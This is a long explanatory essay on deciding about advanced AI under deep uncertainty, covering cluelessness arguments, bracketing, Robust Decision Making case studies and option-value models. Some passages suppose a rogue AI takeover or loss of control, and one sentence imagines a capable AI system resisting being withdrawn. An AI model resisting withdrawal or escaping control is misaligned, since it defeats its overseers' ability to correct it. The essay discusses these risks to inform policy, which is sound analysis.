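In both versions, the research makes a rogue AI takeover two percentage points less likely. Only half of that probability goes to benevolent humans, and most of the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. The research therefore does good overall only if the benevolent human future is worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI future.

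Many readers will find version 2 perverse, since it rates a future under benevolent humans well below one under an AI that seized control. DiGiovanni allows it because humans might be less cooperative than AI systems, or less willing to reflect on their values. Another pair of estimates doesn't depend on that idea. In the first, the research lowers the chance of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point. In the second, it backfires, perhaps by making companies complacent, and raises the chance by the same amount. The net effect is +0.0005 under the first estimate and −0.0045 under the second.

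These examples show that the effect can change sign within DiGiovanni's ranges, but someone who thinks the ranges are too wide can still reject the conclusion. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, for instance, do not think any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for reducing AI risk.

### Replies to the normative premise

In August, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collected replies to the argument in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the related competition drew 76 essays. The judges awarded several smaller prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and the other two, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had also written about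 cluelessness.

One way to reject the normative premise is to defend heuristics. A weak chess player can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a grandmaster would do. Perhaps an altruist can likewise have a good reason to prevent disasters without knowing what an idealised self would conclude. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic justifies a choice only if we have some reason to think it tracks the act's total consequences. Chess players have such a reason because they can check their heuristics against millions of finished games, whereas nobody has a similar record of effects on the distant future.

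Another objection is that people who treat acts as incomparable can end up worse off for no benefit. Suppose a government has chosen Slow but treats Slow and Halt as incomparable. It may then switch to Halt. Next, someone offers it a version of Slow that scores one point less in every state. This version is also incomparable with Halt, so the government may switch again and end up worse off than if it had kept its original policy.

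DiGiovanni answers that this argument assumes decision-tree separability, which roughly means that people must choose at each step without regard to the options they have already given up. A government that remembers turning down the better version of Slow can refuse the worse one. This seems a good answer for a single careful decision-maker, but it is less reassuring for governments, since a new administration may ignore what its predecessor gave up.

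### Replies to the conceptual premise

Critics such as Carl Shulman and Gregory Lewis argue that people make better decisions when they commit to precise best guesses. Geopolitical forecasting provides some support for this, as skilled forecasters' predictions become less accurate when their percentages are rounded. If a rough guess about the far future is even slightly better than chance, acting on it should be better than having no view.

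DiGiovanni makes two objections. First, to show that best guesses lead to better decisions on average, critics have to average over a set of decision problems, and weighting those problems already requires a precise distribution. Second, success in near-term forecasting may not carry over to the far future. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives some support to the second objection, because accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

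dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tried to get past this exchange of intuitions by simulating agents of both kinds. One of the models concerns agents who explore unfamiliar options for long enough to learn which is best, and who then do better than agents who keep to what they know. DiGiovanni granted that exploring could pay off given enough time, but replied that nobody knows how much time there is, or how much harm exploration might do first. This reply has some force for advanced AI, where a failed experiment might leave nobody to learn from it.

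Two of the winning essays try to get more guidance from a set of distributions. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that maximality is too sensitive to outliers. If a thousand distributions favour Slow over Halt, adding one that favours Halt makes the two acts incomparable. Vinding would instead measure how strongly the set favours one act. One proposed formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected values by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

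In the running table, Proceed's expected value ranges from 10 to 90, so its midpoint is 50 and half its width is 40. Halt always scores 30. The formula favours Proceed over Halt by (50 − 30) ÷ (40 + 0) = 0.5. It also favours Slow over Halt, by 0.61, and Proceed over Slow, by just 0.04. Clifton doubts that the formula can guide real choices, because the boundaries of a person's set of distributions are too fuzzy. In the table, for example, if the most optimistic distribution were (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) instead of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the formula would favour Slow over Proceed, though both would still clearly beat Halt.

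Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argues that people can rule out some acts even if they accept imprecise probabilities. Suppose a fourth act, Stall, delays AI without paying for much safety work, and scores 50, 10 and 20 in states A, B and C. No single act beats it under all three distributions, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin between Slow and Halt would do better than Stall under every one of them:

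| Distribution | Stall | Coin toss between Slow and Halt |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 32 | 46 |
| (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 22 | 24.5 |

Thornley would therefore rule out Stall and choose an act that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. This improves on maximality, but Proceed, Slow and Halt all still pass. Clifton also thinks that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an act. For example, a researcher might do the most good under one distribution by staying at a relatively responsible AI company, while under another, staying might be terrible and the researcher should leave and campaign for a pause.

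### Replies to the empirical premise

Many people initially think that unknown effects cancel out. If nobody knows whether the unforeseen effects of slowing AI are good or bad, perhaps everyone should treat them as zero and decide based on the effects they can foresee.

DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which way the effects point is different from having reason to think they cancel exactly. Each newly discovered effect also gives people some information about those still undiscovered, which upsets any balance they had assumed. Robi Rahman, a commenter, called this "great news", since people could update their estimates in the direction the information indicates. DiGiovanni replied that it points in several directions, so it is unclear how people should update overall. The cancelling argument remains reasonable in Greaves's simple cases, where people have no specific reasons on either side,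 but it is much weaker for AI policy, where they have many.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions involve unawareness too. Someone eating a sandwich hasn't considered every way it might kill them, but they aren't clueless about whether to eat it. DiGiovanni accepts that the two kinds of decision differ in degree. People understand sandwiches well and have eaten thousands, so no reasonable way of filling in the missing details changes the decision. But when a decision depends on effects on the whole future, different ways of filling in the details lead to opposite conclusions.

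Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests a way to measure that difference. West treats unawareness as a lack of thinking time: a person may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything that follows from them. On this model, people can estimate how likely they are to have missed something important, and keep thinking until that probability is low. This is promising for overlooked implications of known facts, but it seems less useful for discoveries that depend on facts nobody has yet, such as how a future AI system will behave.

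### Setting aside the effects one cannot assess

If the normative premise is wrong, people might be justified in choosing the act with the better expected consequences, counting only the consequences they can assess. Kollin and colleagues call this "bracketing" and develop two versions of it.

In bottom-up bracketing, the decision-maker asks which act is better for each affected person, sets aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the donation example, they set aside future generations and compare only the two children, so the nets are the better gift by 10 points to 1. They have to assume only that the effects on future generations give no reason to choose either gift, not that those effects cancel out.

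Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an act that is certain to do less good in total. Suppose act X gives Ann 1 point and gives 10 points to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Act Y gives 20 points to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing from X. Y always produces 20 points in total, compared with 11 for X. But it is unclear which act is better for Bob or for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and picks X, which is better for Ann.

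Top-down bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups of people for whom one act is clearly better or the two are equally good. Here Y is clearly better for all three people taken together, so top-down bracketing picks Y. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version for that reason.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the first version. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, not from totals. Ann has a definite complaint if someone chooses Y, but neither Bob nor Carol has a definite complaint about either act. DiGiovanni, a judge of the contest in which the essay shared second prize, found this somewhat persuasive. Still, it is hard to accept a rule that gives up nine points of certain benefit because nobody can say in advance who would receive it.

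Both versions can also rank three acts in a circle, with each one above the next. In response, Kollin and colleagues propose a way to apply bracketing to a series of choices so that people can't trade their way to a worse result. The 2025 essays raise another problem. People can divide an act's effects in many ways, and different divisions may favour different acts. A donor who considers each person separately may reach a different answer from one who considers each region or period.

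Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the far future. Bracketing is less helpful with the running table, because people disagree about what AI will do to those alive now. Proceed might save a patient with an incurable disease in state A but kill the same patient in state B. With a wide set of distributions, it is unclear which act is better for that patient, and much the same is true of everyone else. Bottom-up bracketing would then set everyone aside and leave no basis for a choice.

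### What can still guide action

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other values concerned with the very distant future. DiGiovanni accepts that other values can still guide people, such as a rule against dishonesty or the virtue of compassion. An AI company that has no idea how its work will affect the next thousand years still has a reason not to lie to a regulator about a test result.

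People can also pursue shorter-term aims. A health ministry that wants fewer malaria deaths over the next five years can compare bed nets with other measures, because it understands how they work and has records of earlier programmes. It does not have to know how the resulting larger population would affect the climate in the year 3000.

Some of the strongest arguments for caution about AI have aims of this kind. Jones's case for safety spending and Bostrom's launch model both count only people alive today. Someone who wants to keep those people alive needs to know whether slowing or halting development would make them safer, but not whether a future run by humans would be better for the universe than one run by AI. The value assigned to that comparison reversed the result in DiGiovanni's first pair of estimates. If this person still considers all three distributions reasonable, both E-admissibility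 and maximality permit any act in the running table.

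## Testing policies against many scenarios

Someone who keeps a wide range of probabilities may find, as with the running table, that no act is ruled out. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, starts from the policies instead. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. The goal is a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it isn't the best for any of them.

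### How Robust Decision Making works

An RDM study has five steps:

1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they face and their measures of success. Analysts choose or build a computer model that connects these.
2. The analysts run the model for each policy under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes.
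4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions, or add a new one, and test again.
5. They show the decision-makers the remaining trade-offs, such as higher costs now against fewer failures later.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis "backward". Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best policy for it, so anyone who dislikes the policy can dispute the prediction. In RDM, they start with a policy and identify the conditions that would make it fail. People may agree on what those conditions are even if they disagree about how likely they are.

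There are usually too many combinations of assumptions to test them all. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes how Robalino and Lempert handled this in an early climate study. They compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a mixture of both. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations to represent the rest, and then varied only the five factors that mattered most. The mixture did better than taxes alone when it was at least moderately likely that climate damage would be severe, and also that new technology would improve or spread faster as more people adopted it. The last step in such a study is to search the untested combinations for counterexamples.

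### A water plan that failed in 120 cases

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a part of southern California where towns were rapidly replacing farms. In 2005 it planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. Each case used a different set of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, water-saving technology and how well the agency carried out its plan.

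The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. The analysts examined six uncertain factors and found that costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The managers could then concentrate on that combination.

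RAND also used the method in 2007, before the US Congress voted to renew a law that protects insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. The analysts varied 17 factors to see when the law would save taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to pay for afterwards. Two government bodies had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to the uninsured. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

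These are RAND's own accounts of its work. They show that the method can find a hidden weakness or a decisive assumption, but not that the final decisions turned out better because of it.

### Plans that change with the evidence

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if a warning sign, which planners call a "signpost", appears. In the Inland Empire study, the adaptive version of the 2005 plan began with the same actions as the original, but every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset limit. This change alone cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30.

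The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water, which left 25 failures. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed almost all of them, but would have been the hardest option to carry out. The managers could not use RDM to decide how much extra work was worth doing to avoid the last 25.

A related method, adaptive pathways, maps sequences of policies. The map looks like an underground railway map, with stations where planners can switch policies and dead ends where they can't. This helps planners see when an early choice would close off a later one. For example, a government that lets companies publish the full workings of a powerful AI system can't later recall the copies that people have downloaded.

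An adaptive plan can also be a new option in the running table. Slow scores only 5 in state C. Suppose a fourth act, Slow with a stop, starts like Slow but halts development if tests show that AI systems are becoming harder to control despite the extra safety work. It might score 80 in A, 70 in B and 25 in C, where it scores slightly less than Halt because it stops development later. It would then do at least as well as Slow in every state.

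Those scores assume that the warning appears in state C, in time, and never in A or B. If it comes too late in C, the score is 5, the same as for Slow. A false alarm in A would stop safe development and lower the score towards 30. Making the test more sensitive reduces the risk of a late warning but increases the risk of a false alarm. A water agency can measure the gap between supply and demand, but nobody yet has a reliable test to tell B from C. Some AI companies have nevertheless adopted triggers for extra precautions.

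### Stress tests on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies seven US states, and the rules for sharing its water were due to expire in 2026. The federal Bureau of Reclamation compared options for new rules by testing each one against 400 "traces", or possible sequences of future river flows. Planners had examined more than 100,000 simulations for an earlier study of the river, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit.

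The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains where the traces came from. Some repeat recent flows in a different order, some come from climate models, and 50 reuse flows from a severe drought in the late sixteenth century. About half of the traces are drier than the river's average since 1988. The bureau wanted to know which options would work across this range and what conditions would make each one fail.

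It also let the people affected explore the trade-offs themselves. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 5* (2023) describes a web tool that let people design their own strategies and see the simulated results, even if they had never used the bureau's river model.

None of this produced agreement. Cohen and Fernandez (2026), in *Utah is ‘encouraged’ while Arizona sees the feds’ Colorado River plan*, report that the government published its final study in July after years of stalled negotiations. Opinions differed between the upper and lower parts of the basin. Utah, in the upper basin, was encouraged, but Arizona, in the lower basin, called the plan "draconian". Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, warns that the plan could still lead to a legal fight.

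In August, the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations, with guidelines only for the first two years. This leaves room to adapt, but it also postpones part of the argument. Simulations can show when a reservoir would run low under each set of rules, but not whether Arizona or Utah should give up the water. Countries negotiating over AI would face a similar problem if they agreed that development should slow down but not on whose companies should slow down most.

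### "Good enough" on the running table

RDM researchers also tend to recommend a decision rule called robust satisficing. The decision-maker sets a threshold for an acceptable outcome and picks the act that meets it in the widest range of futures. The table below shows the number of states, out of three, in which each act meets the threshold.

| Lowest acceptable outcome | Proceed | Slow | Halt | Choice |
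|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 (A) | 2 (A and B) | 3 (all) | Halt |
| 50 | 1 (A) | 2 (A and B) | 0 | Slow |
| 90 | 1 (A) | 0 | 0 | Proceed |

The choice of policy depends entirely on the threshold. A threshold of 25 suits someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe and can accept a world without most of AI's benefits. Someone who sets it at 50 considers that world a failure, and someone who sets it at 90 accepts only the best case. Simulations can't show which threshold is right, because that depends on what people value.

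Thresholds reduce the need for exact probabilities, because analysts only have to consider whether the policy will pass or fail. But Helgeson points out that they also hide differences between failures. With a threshold of 50, Halt's 30 in state C counts the same as Proceed's 0, although 30 represents a poorer world and 0 a catastrophe. A government could use two thresholds, one for avoiding catastrophe and one for gaining enough benefit, but it would then have to decide what to do when no act meets both.

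### Does counting scenarios bring probabilities back?

One of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges to robust satisficing is that it may depend on the kind of probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that a policy succeeds in "more" futures, we have to count or measure those futures, and giving each one the same weight looks a lot like calling them equally likely. In the running table, ranking acts by the number of states in which they pass gives the same order as assigning each state a one-third chance and ranking acts by their probability of passing.

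How people divide up the futures can then change the result, as it can when they treat every state as equally likely. RDM studies often define success as low regret. If the largest acceptable regret is 10, Proceed passes only in A, Slow only in B and Halt only in C, so the three acts tie. If someone splits A into five varieties, Proceed passes in five of seven states and wins. The fixed thresholds of 25 and 50 avoid this problem here. At 50, for instance, Slow passes everywhere that Proceed does and also in B, however finely anyone divides the states.

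Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply for people who count probability distributions instead of states. Perhaps no distribution in the set is correct, because the evidence supports only the set as a whole. Counting would then measure how much of the set favours an act, not how likely the act is to succeed. If exactly one distribution were correct, giving each an equal weight would amount to assigning them probabilities, and people could remove the imprecision by averaging them into a single distribution.

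This reply only partly succeeds. RDM researchers often say that the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. Most of their studies also count possible futures, of which exactly one will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that the objection is harder to answer in that case.

The Colorado study shows how judgements about likelihood can enter through the choice of scenarios. The Bureau of Reclamation describes its approach as non-probabilistic, but before choosing 150 traces from a group of 5,600, it removed 996 very wet ones, partly because it considered the high flows dubious and partly to avoid shifting the whole set towards wetter conditions. Doubt about the flows was a sensible reason, but the removal still rests on a judgement about which futures are realistic, and it affects how often each policy appears to fail. An AI study that left out scenarios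 resembling state C as "dubious" would make Slow look much safer.

### Is "good enough" better than "best"?

The other challenge is to explain why an act should be judged by how often it is good enough rather than how often it is best. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed choosing the act that has the highest expected value under the largest share of probability distributions. Starr's rule also favors robust acts, so robustness alone doesn't justify settling for less than the best.

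The economist Herbert Simon, who popularised satisficing, defended it as a way to save time when searching. Someone looking for a flat, for example, can take the first one that meets their needs. But RDM analysts compare policies side by side, so they have already done the searching. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore draw on voting theory for a different defence.

They treat each distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes only for its favourite act. Under robust satisficing, each votes for every act it finds acceptable. Suppose Slow is best under six of ten distributions and Proceed under the other four, so Slow wins by Starr's rule. If someone divides Slow into two versions, one that relies on audits and another on licences, and each is best under three distributions, Proceed wins with four votes to three for each version of Slow. Dividing Slow doesn't hurt its chances if the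 voters can approve both versions. This matters for policy because people can divide almost any option into many variants.

The defence works only if the threshold is fixed. If success means low regret, adding an option can turn a success into a failure, just as it can change the minimax regret choice. Regret can also make a catastrophe look acceptable. If Halt were unavailable, Proceed's regret in state C would be only 5, because the best remaining act, Slow, yields 5. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a climate disaster that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if we could no longer avoid it. They therefore prefer an absolute standard to the regret measure that RDM usually uses.

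A fixed threshold can also accept two acts even when one is better in every state. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing as a first filter and then dropping the inferior act. They admit a bigger gap in their defence, which is that even if approving acts is better than voting for a single favourite, some other voting method without a threshold might be better still.

### A procedure for institutions

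People could ignore these theoretical problems if they knew that RDM led to good decisions. But its long-range uses are too recent for their long-term results to be known, and evaluations so far have mostly covered how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. Mogensen and Thorstad also doubt that earlier experience can supply that evidence, since people who knew what worked over such long periods would not be so deeply uncertain.

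Thorstad has since defended the more modest view that methods such as RDM are heuristics, or practical procedures for making decisions, rather than standards of what makes a decision right. For example, planners trying to protect London from flooding until 2100 have to decide how high to build the wall along the Thames. If it is too low, the city could flood, and if it is too high, taxpayers pay for protection they don't need. Climate models can't reliably predict local water levels that far ahead, but the planners can test different heights against many combinations of water level and urban development without claiming that this process defines the right answer.

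Thorstad argues that the procedure suits institutions better than individuals. A government has the resources for lengthy analysis, and it must include many people in the discussion and be able to explain its decision to the public. This makes the hidden probabilities less troubling, because a useful procedure can rely on simplifications that would be unacceptable in a theory of rational choice. But the lack of long-term results is still a problem, because a procedure needs evidence that it works. A minister who has used RDM can show critics which futures the government considered and where each policy failed, but not that the method usually picks the right policy.

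### What exists for AI

Nobody seems to have published a full RDM study of a major decision about advanced AI, but supporters of the idea have outlined how one might work. They would simulate companies, regulators, AI developers and the public as separate agents, each with its own aims and rules of behaviour. They would then test combinations of policies, such as safety research funding and transparency rules, in tens of thousands of scenarios. According to a 2026 proposal to build such a model for think tanks, no project of this kind existed in AI governance.

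*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not base their policies on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. It recommends tracking what AI systems can do, applying stricter controls to greater risks, and revising the rules repeatedly. This resembles adaptive planning, but governments would still need to decide which tracking results should trigger which controls.

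*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round study conducted in 2024 with 29 European AI experts. The study was designed to bring out conflicts between policy views, including over whether EU rules could cope with future technology, rather than to look for consensus as some Delphi studies do. Such a study could help with the first step of RDM, when people list policies, uncertainties and aims, but it doesn't test how any policy would perform.

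### When nobody trusts the model

RDM grew out of arguments at RAND about simulations that people did not trust. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged the supporters of RAND's combat models to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight they could get from a model whose predictions they couldn't trust.

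RDM researchers answer that a model can show what follows from a set of assumptions even if nobody knows whether the assumptions are true. The running table allows a small test of this kind. Slow's score of 70 in state B depends on how much safety work people would get done in the extra time, which is a disputed question. We can replace the 70 with every score from 0 to 100 and see when the act with the highest expected value changes:

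- With credences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in A, B and C, Proceed is always best.
- With 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, Slow is best if its score in B is above 30. Below that, Proceed is best.
- With 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, Halt is always best.

So the optimist and the pessimist don't need to settle how useful the extra time would be, because the answer wouldn't change their choices. It matters only to the person in the middle, who can favour Slow even if the extra time achieves much less than the table assumes.

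This kind of test is informative only if the model includes the possibilities that matter. Thorstad notes that RDM applies to problems that people understand well enough to model and analyse. River planners disagree about future rainfall, but they know how water moves through a reservoir. There is no comparable agreement about how safety spending affects the chance of keeping control of a highly capable AI system. If a model contains nothing like state C, even a million runs will not show that Slow could fail there, and having so many runs may make people overconfident.

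Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and developing solutions with the people affected. For AI, optimists and pessimists could each supply a model, and analysts could look for policies that do acceptably well in both. Doing well in both would be a stronger argument for a policy than success in a model built by its supporters. But in the running table, only Halt scores at least 25 in all three states, and no policy scores at least 50 in all three. Optimists would still object to a threshold of 25, and a threshold of 50 leaves no policy for both sides to accept.

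Simulation is more promising for narrower questions about AI policy. A regulator could test whether its inspectors would keep up if companies submitted five times as many systems for approval, or how long hospitals could operate during an AI-assisted cyberattack. Analysts can check models of staffing and hospital supplies against real records, which they can't do for models of a world with superintelligence.

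## Waiting for more evidence

A few more years of research might show a government whether state A, B or C is true, which simulations can't do. People who can't decide about advanced AI could therefore wait until they know more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and they have worked out when it is large enough to justify a delay. Some people use this reasoning to argue for delaying advanced AI, and others use it to argue for delaying its regulation.

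### How option value works

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of success, worth 100 points, and a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 400 points. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, the same as never launching it.

If a year's wait would reveal which outcome to expect but cut the gain from success to 90, people would launch only a safe technology, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72. The technology is as risky as before, and the extra 72 points come entirely from being able to decide against launching it if it turns out to be unsafe.

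If people learn nothing during the year, launching at the end of it is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 400 = −8. The risk remains and the gain is smaller, so they would have done better to launch or give up at the start.

Most real evidence falls between these extremes. Suppose a test catches a dangerous technology with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Waiting for the test and launching if the technology passes is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 400, or 80q − 8. A test that catches half of dangerous technologies makes waiting worth 32 points, and one that catches 15% makes it worth 4. Below 10%, the loss from delay exceeds the benefit of the test.

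Waiting also looks worse if someone else may launch in the meantime. Suppose a rival does so with probability p, leaving those who waited 100 points worse off. With perfect learning, waiting is worth 72(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only if p is below about 0.42. With the test that catches half of all dangerous technologies, the threshold falls to about 0.24. A country that expects to learn little therefore has less reason to wait when its rivals are nearly ready to launch.

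Economists first applied this idea to nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that people could either develop now or preserve. Development would destroy the area permanently, but if people preserved it, they could still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that planners who expect to learn more should count the loss of that choice as a cost of development, even if they have no dislike of risk.

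Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average and then decide as if the average were certain. Henry showed that this makes them choose irreversible acts too often. In the example, launching scores the same as giving up when the average is used, and the calculation leaves out the 72 points from waiting.

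Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone building a factory should build immediately only if the expected profit exceeds the value of waiting. In the example, launching is better than giving up if the chance of success is above 80%, but it is better than waiting a year to learn for certain whether it would succeed only if the chance is above about 97.6%.

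The same calculation shows who has the most to gain from learning about AI. In the running table, people who knew the true state would choose Proceed in state A, Slow in B and Halt in C. The table below compares choosing with that knowledge to choosing now, for the three sets of credences used earlier.

| Credences in A, B and C | Best act now | Expected value now | Expected value after learning the state | Most that learning is worth |
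|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Proceed | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | Slow | 62 | 77 | 15 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | Halt | 30 | 41 | 11 |

If waiting lowered the payoff by 10 points in every state, only the optimist would refuse to wait. So people can agree that more evidence would be useful but disagree about whether it is worth waiting for.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

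Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies option value to regulation. Under it, regulators who face an irreversible loss but don't know how likely it is or when it might come should give up something to keep their choices open. Unlike maximin, the principle limits this sacrifice to what the extra flexibility is worth, so it can justify a short delay and reject a long one.

The principle is harder to apply when both choices do permanent damage. A company that installs expensive equipment against a threat can't recover the money if the threat proves minor. If AI is delayed, patients may die whom a new drug would have saved, and those deaths are as permanent as any caused by launching too soon. Bostrom's launch model includes the deaths from delay.

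Even so, the two losses may differ in size and in what remains possible afterwards. A year's delay means losing that year's benefits but leaves people able to launch later, while extinction removes every later choice. This favours waiting if the delay will be temporary and people will learn something during it. Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about whether those conditions would hold.

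### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether or when the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

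Society learns as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm.

In the worked example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot stop using it, and the disaster causes damage worth between one and five times the output of each of these sectors. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies the model's formula to two versions of the new technology.

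| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster takes longer to spread. One reason is that faster improvement would make a disaster worse. The other is that faster growth puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of it.

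Private companies would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, or temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most harm. A single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough, because the companies that could harm society most may have little to lose. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that damages democracy.

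The long delays depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. That would make sense if researchers could discover the danger in a laboratory. It makes less sense for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, because 20 years without apparent harm would be poor evidence of safety if the system had almost no users.

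### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people find out whether AI is harmful only by using it, and that wider use makes them more likely to find out. The model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to use AI. In the second, it can expand use, or cut back if the first period revealed harm and adoption is reversible.

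The table shows how widely society should use AI in the first period under the model, using made-up numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
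| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If people can withdraw AI when it proves harmful, the chance to learn favours adopting it faster. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 35% expects a loss in the first period, but accepts it to find out whether AI is harmful. This is option value again, except that people have to launch AI to get the information.

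If adoption is irreversible, being able to learn more makes optimists and pessimists behave more alike. An optimist who puts the chance of harm at 20% holds back a little to avoid being stuck with a harmful technology everywhere. A pessimist who puts it at 28% would avoid AI altogether if there were nothing to learn, but runs a large trial when there is.

Gans also considers learning through laboratory research. If adoption is reversible, this research gives no reason to adopt faster or slower in the first period, because the results will arrive anyway and people can act on them then. If adoption is irreversible, optimists should wait for the results. Economists who assume different ways of learning can therefore reach opposite conclusions about delay.

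The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans points out that governments already rely on advance testing for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in use. Tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a school could try an AI tutor for a month without learning whether pupils lose the habit of working things out for themselves.

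The harms Gans considers are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society could survive and correct. Learning through use helps much less with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to apply the lesson. In state C, a wide release of highly capable AI might cause the catastrophe at the same time as it produces clear evidence of the danger.

Many decisions involve both harms that can be corrected after they appear and harms that may not be. A company can learn through use that its current system gives bad medical advice, and then withdraw the system. It can't safely find out in the same way whether a much more capable successor would resist being withdrawn. Critics of pausing AI development argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Before about 2020, these researchers had nothing like today's general-purpose models, and much of their work was theoretical. A pause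 might therefore prevent some of the learning it was meant to allow time for.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. People learn about the danger as the scale increases and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to gamble, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all of the harm.

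The regulator could set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. For example, the regulator might each year let the company double the computing power it uses to train a model, but allow no increase after a worrying test result. The company may always go slower than the limit.

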